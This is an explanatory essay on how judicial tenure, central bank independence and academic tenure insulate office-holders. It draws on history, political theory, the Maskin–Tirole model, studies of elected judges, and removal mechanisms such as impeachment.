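# Judicial tenure, central bank independence and academic tenure as hard-to-revoke grants of autonomy

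## What makes a grant of autonomy hard to take back?

Judicial tenure, central bank independence and academic tenure protect certain office-holders from the people who appoint or pay them. A US federal judge can rule against the president who nominated her and keep her seat for life. A central banker can raise interest rates in an election year, and a tenured professor can publish work that embarrasses the university. In each case, someone with power over these officials earlier chose to give up part of that power and put the decision into a rule. Insulation is the general name for rules that protect officials from dismissal, pay cuts or orders by those who would otherwise control them.

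None of these grants is absolute. Congress can remove a judge, a court can force a European central banker to retire, and a university can dismiss a professor after a hearing. The grants differ in how many people must agree to a removal, what grounds it requires, and whether the party bound by the limits on removal can repeal them.

### Why a principal gives up control

Economists and political scientists describe delegation as a principal, such as a legislature, a government or the public, handing a task to an agent, who carries it out. The mandate is the task and its limits. Delegation always carries a risk, because agents have their own interests and usually know more about the work than the principal does. Principals ordinarily manage this risk by monitoring agents, rewarding good work and, as a last resort, dismissing them.

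Many lawyers think the other remedies depend on the power to dismiss. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended the protection against dismissal at will for members of the Federal Trade Commission, the US regulator of competition and consumer protection. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on James Madison's 1789 description of a "chain of dependence" that runs from the lowest officer up to the president and from the president to the community. Roberts added that officers whom the president cannot control do not become independent, and often end up more dependent on Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could lead to "submission, instability, and even oppression", according to AP's *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026).

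The best-known explanation for why a principal would give up the power to dismiss is commitment. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), observed that a bargainer can gain by destroying his own freedom to retreat, because the other side then has to believe him. Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), applied a similar thought to a person who foresees his own weakness. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it and drowning, so he had his sailors stop their ears with wax and tie him to the mast until the ship was well past. The wax mattered as much as the rope, because it kept the sailors from hearing any later order to untie him.

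The Continental Congress made a choice of this sort in 1781. It had printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that the currency was almost worthless, and George Washington feared mutiny in the army. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Congress concluded that it would have to "tie its own hands" and gave the job of issuing money to a new Bank of North America, whose directors answered only to private shareholders. The argument for a modern independent central bank is similar, though the economic theory behind it came much later.

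Politicians also grant autonomy for reasons other than commitment, and commitment may not be the most common reason. Peter Conti-Brown, in *Independence and Institutional Design* (2020), sorts the reasons for separating an institution from its makers into expertise, personal neutrality and partisan neutrality. A legislature may want competent work or an honest estimate, which is why the US Congress has its own non-partisan budget office. It may want a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome, such as a court. Partisan neutrality covers what Conti-Brown calls "Odyssean independence", in which politicians bind themselves, but it also covers two less flattering motives. Politicians may create an independent body so that somebody else takes the blame for unpopular choices, or they may insulate a body to bind their opponents.

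Conti-Brown's example of the last motive is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 almost entirely with Democratic votes. The founding act let the bureau's director draw money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, up to a ceiling that rose to 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. It also barred the congressional appropriations committees from reviewing the sum, so Republicans who won seats in Congress later that year could not cut the bureau's funding through the annual budget. But a Republican president after 2016 could still appoint new leadership, and the bureau's priorities changed. Because the act protected the bureau from congressional appropriators but not from the president, Conti-Brown asks "independent from whom?", a question he takes from the literature on company boards.

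Elster came to a similar doubt. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he withdrew much of the analogy between a constitution and Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, because constitution-makers mostly bind other people. The objection has force, since a generation that grants life tenure to its own appointees restrains its successors far more than itself. The grant may still be a good one, because a successor government may also gain from being unable to print money or punish judges. But it then has to be defended by its results, because the Ulysses analogy assumes a consent that later governments did not give.

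### Person, decision and mandate

A principal who dislikes what an insulated official is doing can try to act against the official, the decision or the mandate. Acting against the official means dismissal, forced retirement, refusal of a second term or a pay cut. Acting against the decision means using an override, a lawful power to set a ruling or policy aside while its maker stays in office, as Congress does when it rewrites a statute because it dislikes how judges have read it. Acting against the mandate means changing the official's task through a new inflation target, a narrower jurisdiction or, at the extreme, abolition.

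Dismissing a judge or governor warns the others, while an override leaves them as safe as they were. Roberts described the effect of such a threat in *Cook*, which arose from President Donald Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors. If any alleged misstep, past or present, could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would know it, and the knowledge would weigh on him "as he decided what to say and how to vote". The power to remove people can therefore influence decisions without anybody issuing an order. It can also let a president appoint a majority. WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026) included the judgement that Trump, had he succeeded against Cook, would almost certainly have tried to remove other governors until he had named a majority of the board.

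Andrew Jackson used the mandate route against the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress had chartered in 1816 for a limited term. He could not take control of the bank through appointments, because private shareholders chose 20 of its 25 directors and the president could appoint and remove only the other five. Instead, when Congress passed a bill in 1832 to extend the charter, he vetoed it, won re-election and let the charter expire. The directors' security could not protect them once the institution was gone, and nearly 80 years passed before Congress tried again. Roberts's opinion attributes the financial panics of the intervening decades "in no small part" to Jackson, a strong causal claim that some economic historians reject for the panic of 1837. Jackson could not use this route to remove only the features he objected to, so the whole institution was lost.

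The distinction also helps match remedies to faults. A judge who takes bribes calls for dismissal, and a bad ruling calls for an override. Drift is an insulated body's lasting departure from its mandate or from what its creators expected. It may involve no misconduct, and dismissing one member will seldom cure it.

### Tenure, money and the last word

Insulation usually combines secure tenure, secure money and final decisions. Secure tenure takes one of two forms. US federal judges hold office "during good behaviour", an old legal phrase meaning until misconduct is established. Central bankers more often serve long fixed terms and can be removed only for cause, meaning on stated or recognised grounds such as misconduct, and never for disagreement over policy. Long, staggered terms also limit how many seats one government can fill. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve staggered 14-year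 terms, one of which ends every two years, so a president can count on filling only two seats in a four-year term unless governors leave early.

Financial protection can cover a person's pay or an institution's budget. The US Constitution forbids Congress to reduce a federal judge's salary while the judge remains in office, but Congress still approves the courts' annual budget. The Federal Reserve's budget is better protected because it funds its own operations without congressional appropriations. Professors have the least financial protection, since a tenure contract protects the post but rarely guarantees a level of pay as explicitly as the Constitution does for judges.

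The other two matter only if the official's decisions are final. An official with a secure job has no autonomy if a minister can reverse every decision. Autonomy is nearly as weak when the decisions are final but the minister can dismiss the official at short notice, because the official will weigh the risk of dismissal when making them.

### The ladder of entrenchment

Entrenchment means placing a rule where it is harder to change than ordinary law. How firmly a grant of autonomy binds later governments depends less on its wording than on the kind of rule that contains it. Contracts and internal regulations, on which much academic tenure rests, are the least entrenched. Next is the ordinary statute, which a legislature can repeal with the same size of majority that passed it. In some countries, laws on certain subjects need a supermajority. Hungary's constitution requires two-thirds of the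 members of parliament present for laws on the courts and the central bank, which is a high bar unless one party or alliance holds two-thirds of the seats, as the governing alliance did after the 2010 election. A national constitution is usually harder to change. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then the consent of 38 of the 50 states. A treaty among states can be harder still, because each signatory has a veto. The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, owes its independence to treaties that all 27 members of the European Union would have to agree to revise.

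| Office | Length of term | Who can remove | On what ground | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal judge | Life | Senate, after House impeachment | Treason, bribery, "high crimes and misdemeanors" | Congress and the states, by constitutional amendment |
| Federal Reserve governor | 14 years, staggered | President, subject to court review | "Cause", after notice and a chance to reply | Congress, by ordinary statute |
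| ECB Executive Board member | 8 years, non-renewable | EU Court of Justice, at the ECB's request | Serious misconduct or unfitness for office | All EU member states, by treaty |
| Tenured US professor | No fixed end | University governing board | Adequate cause or financial emergency | University; state legislature for public ones |

A grant can be strong in one column and weak in another. The ECB board member has a much shorter term than the judge but is protected by a rule that is probably harder to amend. Governments cannot remove that board member and have to wait for the term to end. The Federal Reserve governor has a long term, but the president, who can dismiss her, also has the most immediate interest in her vote. Congress could drop the words "for cause" by passing a bill, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*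 (2026) points out, or it could list the permitted grounds for dismissal and specify the hearing required.

Courts can also strike down a protection that ranks low in the legal hierarchy if it conflicts with higher law. The Federal Trade Commission's statute gave commissioners seven-year terms and allowed their removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A unanimous Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1935. Congress never repealed it, but in June 2026 six justices held that it violated the separation of powers, ending 91 years of settled expectation.

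In *Cook* the Court upheld the similar protection for Federal Reserve governors, by five votes to four, because the central bank follows the historical tradition of the First and Second Banks. The ruling allows Congress to protect the governors but does not require it to, so Congress can still repeal the protection. The holding may also be less secure than it looks. The government had not contested the point, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, called the question outside the scope of the case and saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

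### Independence in law and in practice

The table covers only legal independence, the protection written in law. Lawyers tend to define independence only in these terms. In *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, the law firm Paul Weiss defines an independent federal agency as one whose principal officers have statutory protection from removal by the president for political reasons. Practical independence is officials' actual freedom from pressure, which can be greater or smaller than the law provides.

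Conti-Brown illustrates the gap between legal and actual independence with a company director who plays golf with the chief executive. The director may pass every legal test of independence and still be unable to judge the executive's deals impartially. Conti-Brown thinks no institution can achieve the separation from other people's interests that independence promises. He places independence somewhere between a legal fiction, which is useful though everyone knows it is untrue, and a myth, which its adherents cannot risk admitting is untrue. He argues that central bankers deny that ideology plays any part in their work, even where experts disagree and the choice depends on values, because admitting it would weaken their legitimacy. He also thinks the image of the mast and the rope describes very little of how the Federal Reserve works, though it remains a powerful defence of the institution.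 "Myth" may be too strong a word for an arrangement that did keep Cook in her post, but it is fair to warn that a statute alone does not show how autonomous an institution is.

For most of the Federal Reserve's history, custom protected its governors more than the law did. No president had tried to fire one in 111 years, so nobody had needed to establish what counted as "cause" for removal. Then political pressure grew while the statute stayed the same. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, over cost overruns on building renovations. According to WDIY, it dropped the case after a Republican senator threatened to obstruct the confirmation of Powell's successor. The senator's threat ended the investigation, and the "for cause" protection played no visible part. Trump had threatened to fire Powell if he did not leave the board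 when his term as chair ended in May 2026, but Powell stayed on as a governor.

In Cook's case, by contrast, her legal protection has held, and the pressure on her has continued in a lawful form. The Supreme Court decided that she was entitled to notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it. In October 2026 Trump named a committee of three officials from his own administration to hear the allegations, which concern mortgage applications she made before joining the board and which she denies. The closed hearing is due on 14 December, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Her lawyer has questioned the panel's impartiality and, as CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* reported, maintains that she has no legal obligation to appear.

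## Why were judges given tenure, and does it change how they judge?

### From the king's pleasure to good behaviour

Until the late seventeenth century, English judges were in effect servants of the king, who appointed them, decided how much and when to pay them, and could dismiss them. Some defied him anyway. *The Value of Judicial Independence* (Klerman and Mahoney, 2003) gives the example of Edward Coke, who repeatedly stood up to James I until the king removed him. James II removed twelve judges in four years, mostly because they would not accept that he could suspend the law in particular cases.

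Parliament replaced James II with William III in the revolution of 1688–89, but it did not give judges tenure at once. A committee removed a tenure clause from the Bill of Rights, and William and his allies blocked two further bills in 1692. William appointed his judges "during good behaviour" but kept the right to go back to the old practice. In March 1701 the House of Commons added the judges' clause to a bill securing a Protestant succession to the throne, which William wanted and could hardly refuse to sign.

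Under the *Act of Settlement, 1701*, judges would hold their commissions *quamdiu se bene gesserint*, Latin for "as long as they behave well", at fixed salaries. The crown could still remove a judge if both Houses of Parliament requested it in a formal address, and the Act did not limit the grounds for a request. The king would therefore share with Parliament a power to dismiss judges that he had held alone. An early draft had let either House secure a removal. The king's supporters raised the requirement to both, and Klerman and Mahoney suggest they may have hoped the Commons would then reject the whole clause.

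The change was more gradual than its reputation suggests. The clause took effect only when the crown passed to the House of Hanover in 1714, so it never bound William. Some judges had good-behaviour tenure before the Act, and some commissions at the king's pleasure continued after it. Parliament did not ensure until 1761 that judges would stay in office when a monarch died. The protection has always rested on ordinary legislation. The *Act of Settlement (1700)*, as the official statute book dates it, no longer contains the clause, and the rule is now in a later statute.

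The same year Parliament completed the protection at home, George III decided, on the advice of his Board of Trade, that judges in the American colonies would serve at royal pleasure. The Declaration of Independence listed this among its grievances in 1776: "He has made Judges dependent on his Will alone". Most of the new states then wrote tenure during good behaviour into their constitutions. Five of them also copied the English power of removal at the legislature's request, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Good Behavior Clause* (2025), by the federal judge David Stras and the law professor Ryan Scott.

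The convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787 rejected the same power by seven votes to one. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania called it a contradiction to let judges serve during good behaviour and yet remove them without a trial. Article III, which covers the courts, therefore adopts the English tenure but leaves impeachment, a trial for serious wrongdoing, as the only way to remove a judge.

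### Hamilton's argument

Alexander Hamilton defended this design in two essays of May 1788, while the states were deciding whether to ratify the Constitution. In *The Federalist 78*, he first argued that courts are weak. The executive commands the army and the legislature controls the money, while judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and depend on the executive even to carry out their rulings. He concluded that courts acting alone could never endanger the general liberty of the people, and that they would always be at risk of being overawed by the other branches. He thought nothing would strengthen them as much as permanent office.

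Hamilton then explained that judges needed this strength to uphold the Constitution's limits on Congress, such as the ban on punishing people for acts that were lawful when they did them, which would mean little if nobody enforced them. He argued that the people are the principal and the legislators their agents, so a statute that exceeds the agents' instructions is void. Denying this would mean that "the deputy is greater than his principal". A judge who sets aside such a statute is therefore enforcing the people's instructions without claiming superiority over the legislature.

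Hamilton saw a danger in the public as well as in legislators, because passing "ill humours" may make a majority want to oppress a minority. He accepted that the people may change their constitution whenever they wish, but held that a temporary majority has no authority to ignore it until they do. Resisting such a majority takes unusual courage, and he thought nobody could expect it of a judge who would soon need reappointment. If the president or Congress controlled reappointment, judges would try to please that branch. If the two shared it, judges would be afraid to offend either. If the voters controlled it, judges would be too ready "to consult popularity".

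His last argument was that permanent posts were needed to recruit good judges. A free country accumulates a great mass of law and precedent, few people have both the learning and the honesty to apply it, and those who do would not leave a profitable legal practice for a temporary post.

Hamilton's *Federalist 79* (1788) defended the ban on cutting judges' pay because "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". He argued that Congress had to remain free to raise salaries because money loses value and a judge may serve for decades. The president's pay can stay fixed because a presidential term lasts only four years.

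Hamilton also opposed removing judges for failing mental powers. Nobody can measure the mind, he wrote, so any such test would be used to settle personal and party grudges. New York made its judges retire at 60, and Hamilton disliked that too, partly because few people outlived their mental vigour and partly because a country without pensions should not deprive old men of their income. This part of his case has held up worst, because federal judges now have generous pensions and many people live well into the years when the mind commonly declines.

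### The objection Hamilton was answering

Ten weeks earlier, a New York opponent of the Constitution had attacked the same provisions in *Brutus XV* (March 1788). Brutus called it proper for judges to hold office during good behaviour "provided they were made properly responsible", but he complained that the Constitution had copied the security of English judges without copying the checks on them.

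In England, Brutus pointed out, the House of Lords could correct the courts' errors, and Parliament could pass a new statute if it disliked how judges had read an old one. English judges also never claimed the power to strike down an act of Parliament. The US Supreme Court would have that power with no court above it, and no new statute could undo its reading of the Constitution. Congress could impeach judges for crimes but not for error or incompetence. Brutus concluded that people in such a position "will generally soon feel themselves independent of heaven itself".

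Brutus also questioned whether the English reason for tenure applied to America. English judges needed protection from a hereditary king, who had an incentive to extend the powers he would pass on to his children. America had no such king, and the officials who appointed its judges would leave office after a few years. Brutus would have let elected legislators make the final decision on what the Constitution meant, because voters could remove them if they abused that power.

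Hamilton answered part of Brutus's argument. To the charge that judges might substitute their own wishes for the law, he replied that they could do the same when reading any statute, so the charge, if it proved anything, would prove that there should be no separate judges at all. He did not address Brutus's point that Congress can rewrite a statute that judges have misread but cannot amend the Constitution by itself. Brutus wanted a way to override the judges' decisions, and Hamilton's reasons for secure tenure do not show why there should be none.

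McGinnis (2022), in *Comparing the Court and the Fed*, warns that insulated officials may impose their own values, or may judge badly because they are few and hear little from outside. Learning and precedent, which Hamilton relied on, offer some protection against both dangers, though McGinnis notes that precedent is itself only the past opinion of a small group.

### Why politicians accept independent judges

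Hamilton explained why a country should want judges with secure tenure, but not why politicians who could control the courts would give up that control. Economists and political scientists have offered several answers.

One explanation applies the previous section's commitment argument to debt. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that a government can always gain in the short run by defaulting on its loans or seizing property, so lenders and investors distrust its promises. Charles II had defaulted with impunity. Judges whom the king cannot dismiss make the promises more believable, so the government can borrow more cheaply. But the theory doesn't easily explain why the king, whose government did the borrowing, was the main opponent of the judges' clause in 1701. Klerman and Mahoney also doubt the theory because an ordinary statute could have revoked the tenure, and because a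 judgment against the crown is worth little if nobody can make the crown pay.

In *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (1975), William Landes and Richard Posner argued that interest groups offer votes and campaign money in return for favourable laws, and will offer more for a law that lasts. If judges took orders from whichever legislature was in office, a new majority could undo an old bargain by telling them to read the law differently. Independent judges who apply a statute as its makers meant it protect the bargain, so legislators benefit from a court that their successors cannot control. The theory's weakness is that judges secure enough to ignore the new majority can also ignore the old one, and nothing in the theory obliges them to respect the original deal.

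J. Mark Ramseyer (1994), in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, argued that how much freedom a democracy gives its judges depends on what parties expect from future elections. A party that expects to lose office at times will tolerate independent courts while it governs, because it wants judges whom its rivals cannot command. It has little reason to do so if it expects to keep winning. Ramseyer mainly contrasted the United States, where the parties alternate in power, with Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party governed without a break from 1955 to 1993. Japanese judges were formally independent, but the courts' own central administration decided their postings, and Ramseyer argued that judges who ruled against the party's interests tended to have worse careers.

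Tom Ginsburg (2003), in *Judicial Review in New Democracies*, developed the same reasoning into a theory of insurance. People drafting a constitution do not know whether they will win the elections held under it, and the less certain they are, the more they want a strong court to turn to if they lose. In South Korea in 1987, no political camp could count on winning, and the drafters created a powerful constitutional court. Taiwan's court stayed weaker as long as one party dominated.

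The insurance theory suits the Act of Settlement better than the commitment theory does. Members of Parliament were preparing for a foreign dynasty whose conduct nobody could predict, and the clause bound only future kings. But tenure protects the losing side only if the winners respect it. After losing the election of 1800, the Federalists created sixteen new circuit judgeships before leaving office, and the next Congress abolished them.

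### The politician and the judge

These theories leave open whether the public gets better decisions. Maskin and Tirole built a simple mathematical model to answer that question in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), where "judge" means any official who does not have to seek re-election.

In the model, an official chooses between two actions, one of which is right for the public. The public favours the "popular" action, which is right with probability *p*. The official knows which action is right. With probability *π* she wants what is good for the public, and otherwise she wants the opposite.

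Suppose the popular action is right 60 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.6) and 70 per cent of officials share the public's interest (*π* = 0.7). An official who has to please the voters and cares mainly about staying in office chooses the popular action even when she knows it is wrong, so she is right 60 per cent of the time and the voters gain nothing from her knowledge. Economists call this pandering. A tenured official follows her own preference and is right 70 per cent of the time. If only half of all officials share the public's interest, the tenured official is right 50 per cent of the time and the panderer does better. In this simple case, tenure is worthwhile when officials are more reliable than public opinion.

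Whether an elected official panders depends on how much she values the perks of office compared with making the decision she prefers. Suppose she values making that decision at 10 and the perks of a term at 5. In the next term she would enjoy both, worth 15, or 13.5 if she discounts the future by a tenth. That is more than 10, so she gives up her preferred decision now to be re-elected. If the perks were worth nothing to her, the next term would be worth only 9, and she would make her preferred decision now.

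The full model has two periods with an election between them. This adds a benefit of elections missing from the one-period example, since voters can learn something about an official from what she did and replace her if they dislike it. The table gives the expected number of right decisions out of two.

| Who decides | Formula | *p* = 0.6, *π* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.6, *π* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 2*p* | 1.20 | 1.20 |
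| Tenured official | 2*π* | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Elected official who panders | *p* + *π* | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| Elected official with little wish to stay | *π*[1 + *π* + 2*p*(1 − *π*)] | 1.44 | 1.05 |
| Elected official, when voters soon learn who was right | 1 + *π* | 1.70 | 1.50 |

An elected official who panders in the first period and does as she likes in the second always ranks between the referendum and the tenured official. If all elected officials behaved this way, elections would never be the best arrangement.

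The official with little wish to stay in office does slightly better than the tenured one, 1.44 against 1.40, because voters can replace her. She follows her own view in the first period, and voters use her action to judge whether she shares their interest. If she chose the popular action, the chance that she does rises from 0.70 to 0.78. If she chose the unpopular one, it falls to 0.61 and they replace her. Most of the officials replaced this way were serving the voters well, but on average removing them improves the choice of official.

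Elections improve decisions most when voters are likely to find out before the vote whether a decision was right, because even a self-interested official then has reason to choose correctly. So the case for tenure is strongest where the results of a decision are slow to appear. It is also stronger where finding the right answer takes work, because an official who intends to follow the polls has no reason to study the problem. Maskin and Tirole conclude that technical decisions suit judges or appointed experts better than politicians.

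In a second version of the model, the majority knows what it wants, but its choice may harm a minority. Suppose that the majority's choice brings society a gain of 1 in 70 per cent of cases, and in the other 30 per cent harms the minority so badly that society loses 4. A referendum always follows the majority, so its average result is 0.7 − 1.2, or −0.5. A tenured official who has a 40 per cent chance of siding with the majority, a 20 per cent chance of siding with the minority and a 40 per cent chance of weighing both fairly raises the average to 0.08. If society loses only 0.5 in the harmful cases, the referendum does better, averaging 0.55 against the official's 0.50. Maskin and Tirole read the US Constitution as a way of sorting the two kinds of case. A claim that a law breaches a constitutional right is a sign that a minority may be in danger, and it sends the matter to judges with life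 tenure.

Two of their other results are closer to Brutus's view than to Hamilton's. The first is that unelected officials should have narrower discretion, because voters learn nothing useful from the decisions of someone they cannot replace. The second is that elected officials should make the most important decisions, because on those decisions they will care enough about their legacy to risk unpopularity. The US Supreme Court fits that advice badly because it decides some of the country's most important questions, although it can rule only on the cases that come before it.

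The model does not justify appointment for life either. A judge who serves one period and leaves does as well on average as one who serves two, since the benefit comes from having no re-election to win. If the public dislikes risk, replacing judges more often is better, until the cost of training new ones outweighs the gain. The model also assumes that every official knows the right answer, so a tenured judge may have the wrong aims but is never mistaken. It therefore cannot measure the danger of bad judgement by a small, isolated group.

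### Judges who face the voters

American states choose and retain their judges in many different ways, and researchers have used the variety to test whether elections change judging.

Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied trial judges in Pennsylvania, who keep their seats through a yes-or-no vote every ten years. They expected judges to become harsher as the vote approached, because voters would notice a lenient sentence that went wrong far more readily than an excessive one. They found this pattern in 22,095 criminal cases from the 1990s, and attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of additional imprisonment in those cases to approaching elections.

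Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman found in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (2013) that judges in Washington State gave sentences for serious crimes that were around 10 per cent longer at the end of their electoral cycle than at the beginning. Much of the difference came from sentences above the state's guideline range, which became about 50 per cent more frequent over the cycle.

The kind of person who becomes an elected judge is unlikely to explain these results, because the same judges sentence differently at different times. The results do not show which sentences were right, and someone who trusts the voters could argue that judges are too lenient when no election is near. But the date of the next election has no bearing on what an offender deserves, and two people who committed the same crime received different punishments because of it. In the model's terms this looks like pandering,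 since the voters Huber and Gordon describe know little about the cases and see mainly one kind of mistake.

*Judicial Selection and Death Penalty Decisions* (Brandice Canes-Wrone, Tom Clark and Jason Kelly, 2014) examined more than 2,000 capital cases that state supreme courts decided between 1980 and 2006. It found that elections pushed judges towards the popular side, and that the pressure to uphold death sentences was strongest where judges ran without party labels. Reformers had introduced non-partisan elections to keep politics out of the courts. One likely reason is that voters who cannot rely on a party label pay more attention to a single notorious ruling.

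Comparisons between elected and appointed judges are less clear. Maskin and Tirole cite Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne (2003), who found that workers filed more charges of employment discrimination in states where judges had to win re-election. Besley and Payne attributed this to judges' incentive to be generous to these plaintiffs, rather than to the kind of people elections select. Among states that appointed judges, those that did so for life had the fewest charges. The number of charges is an indirect measure, because it reflects how workers responded to the courts and doesn't show whether the extra claims deserved to win.

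By contrast, Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati and Eric Posner (2010) found in *Professionals or Politicians* that appointed judges did not perform better overall than elected ones. They compared judges on the highest courts of the fifty states by how many opinions they wrote, how often courts in other states cited them, and how willing they were to disagree with colleagues from their own party. An earlier version of the paper reported that appointed judges wrote somewhat better opinions, while elected judges wrote many more.

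This contradicts the sentencing studies less than it seems to. Choi and his colleagues measured productivity, influence and independence from party, and a judge can do well on all of these and still sentence more harshly before an election. Few appointed state judges have tenure like that of federal judges. Most must at some point win a retention vote or persuade a governor, legislature or commission to reappoint them. Henning Bohn and Robert Inman (1996) even found signs that elected state judges were more independent than appointed ones. That makes sense if the pressure comes from the state government, since elected judges don't owe it their jobs. Hamilton had predicted that every kind of periodic appointment would make judges dependent on somebody, and the evidence from the states is mostly about which kind of dependence does more harm.

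### What English tenure changed

England allows a comparison before and after the law changed. Klerman and Mahoney examined London share prices around the days when the judges' clause advanced or ran into trouble in Parliament. If investors believed that independent courts would protect property and contracts, shares should have risen when the clause appeared. As one check, they used the prices of the same shares in Amsterdam. News from London took about three days to arrive there, so Amsterdam prices were a rough guide to how the shares would have moved without the news.

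In the published version of 2005, Klerman and Mahoney reported that the legislation on tenure went with large and statistically significant gains in share prices. Later laws that raised judges' salaries or otherwise improved their position had positive effects that were too small to be individually significant. The test is limited because few companies had traded shares, Europe was on the edge of a major war, and the Commons added other restrictions on the crown to the same bill on the same days. Klerman and Mahoney argue that those restrictions, which angered the king and put the bill at risk, would have pushed prices down, so the rise understates the value of the judges' clause. Even so, share prices reflect what investors expected of the courts, and the judges' actual decisions might have disappointed them.

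Murrell (2021), in *Did the Independence of Judges Reduce Legal Development in England, 1600–1800?*, measured the quality of judges' rulings by how often later cases cited them. The Act of Settlement changed tenure for only some judges, so he could compare courts and years with secure tenure against those without it, controlling for the judges' backgrounds and the number of cases they heard. The title of an earlier version, *Judicial Tenure and the Slowing of Legal Development in England, 1600-1800*, contradicts the usual account, in which judges with secure tenure laid the legal foundations of a modern economy.

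Both findings could be true. A judge with tenure may put less effort into impressing other lawyers, which may make his rulings less useful as precedents. But citations do not measure whether he was fair to a merchant suing the crown, the kind of case lenders and investors cared about most.

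## How can a judge with life tenure be removed or overruled?

Congress has more checks on federal judges than Brutus acknowledged in 1788, when he complained that Americans had copied the security of English judges and left out the checks on them. It can remove a judge, rewrite a statute that judges have misread, propose a constitutional amendment, take some kinds of cases away from the courts and change the number of judges. Politicians have used all of these powers, but most of them only rarely in the past half-century, for reasons that differ from one power to the next.

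### Impeachment and removal by address

The House of Representatives can impeach, or formally charge, a federal judge by a simple majority. The Senate then tries the judge and can convict only if two-thirds of the members present agree. A convicted judge loses office at once, but the judge's past rulings stand. According to Ballotpedia's *Impeachment of federal judges*, the House has impeached 15 federal judges, of whom the Senate convicted eight and acquitted four, while three resigned before their trials ended. As of December 2026, the most recent impeachment was that of Thomas Porteous of Louisiana in 2010.

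John Pickering of New Hampshire, the first judge to lose office this way, had committed no crime. He was charged with mental instability and drunkenness on the bench, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Impeachments of Federal Judges*. The Senate convicted him on 12 March 1804, and the House impeached the Supreme Court justice Samuel Chase the same day.

Chase was a combative Federalist, and the Federalists had lost power in the election of 1800. President Thomas Jefferson's Republicans accused him of conducting political trials oppressively and of attacking their party in a speech to a grand jury. The Republicans held 25 of the 34 seats in the Senate and needed 23 votes to convict, but no charge received more than 19. Several Republican senators evidently thought that Chase had behaved badly but would not call it a "high crime". If the Senate had convicted him, the Republicans could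 have removed other Federalist justices, and many expected Chief Justice John Marshall to be next. Jefferson later wrote that impeachment was "not even a scare-crow" to judges.

*Impeachment*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee (Luther, 2026), lists abuse of official power as the charge against Samuel Chase, James Peck (impeached in 1830) and Charles Swayne (impeached in 1904). The Senate acquitted all three, and has acquitted only one other judge. In March 2025, President Trump called for the impeachment of James Boasberg, a judge who had halted some deportations. Chief Justice Roberts responded that impeachment "is not an appropriate response to disagreement concerning a judicial decision".

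That limit is a custom that no court can enforce, because the Supreme Court held in *Nixon v. United States* (1993) that courts may not review how the Senate conducts an impeachment trial. Much of the protection probably comes from the two-thirds Senate vote required for removal, as no party has held that many seats since the 1960s. A party that did could decide for itself what counts as a "high crime".

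Impeachment remains a slow remedy for corruption and crime. Seven of the eight judges convicted by the Senate sat on trial courts, according to the Federal Bar Association's *When Federal Judges Are Impeached*. The eighth, Robert Archbald, had improper business dealings with people whose cases came before him. Walter Nixon, the Mississippi judge in the 1993 case, kept drawing his salary in prison after a jury convicted him of lying to a grand jury, until the Senate removed him in 1989. The number of Senate convictions understates the effect of the impeachment power because some judges leave office first. Abe Fortas resigned in 1969 over a paid arrangement with the family foundation of a man under investigation for securities fraud. Nix, writing for the History channel's website, describes him as the only Supreme Court justice to resign under threat of impeachment.

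Parliament has completed Britain's procedure for removing a senior judge only once, although the procedure looks much easier than the American one. The crown can still dismiss a senior judge at the request of both Houses, as under the Act of Settlement, and each House needs only a simple majority. In 1830 Parliament secured the dismissal of Sir Jonah Barrington, a judge of the Irish admiralty court who had taken money that litigants had paid into the court. Britain has had far fewer senior judges than the United States, which partly explains why it has removed fewer. Parliament also has less to gain than Congress from dismissing a judge, because it can reverse any ruling by passing a statute.

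### Discipline by other judges

Impeachment is far too drastic for a judge who is abusive, slow or failing. In 1980 Congress passed the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act, which lets federal judges discipline one another. Garcia (2025) sets out the steps in *Newman v. Moore*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington. Anyone may file a complaint with the judge's circuit, a regional or specialised group of courts. The circuit's chief judge can dismiss the complaint or appoint a special committee with the power to demand evidence. The committee reports to the circuit's judicial council, a panel of judges, which may censure the judge, ask the judge to retire or stop assigning the judge new cases "on a temporary basis for a time certain". The council may not remove a judge from office.

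The Judicial Conference, the national policymaking body of the federal courts, hears appeals from the councils and can tell the House that it thinks impeachment is warranted. It did so with Alcee Hastings, a Florida judge whom a jury had acquitted of conspiring to take a bribe. His fellow judges investigated and concluded that he had lied at his trial, and the Senate removed him in 1989.

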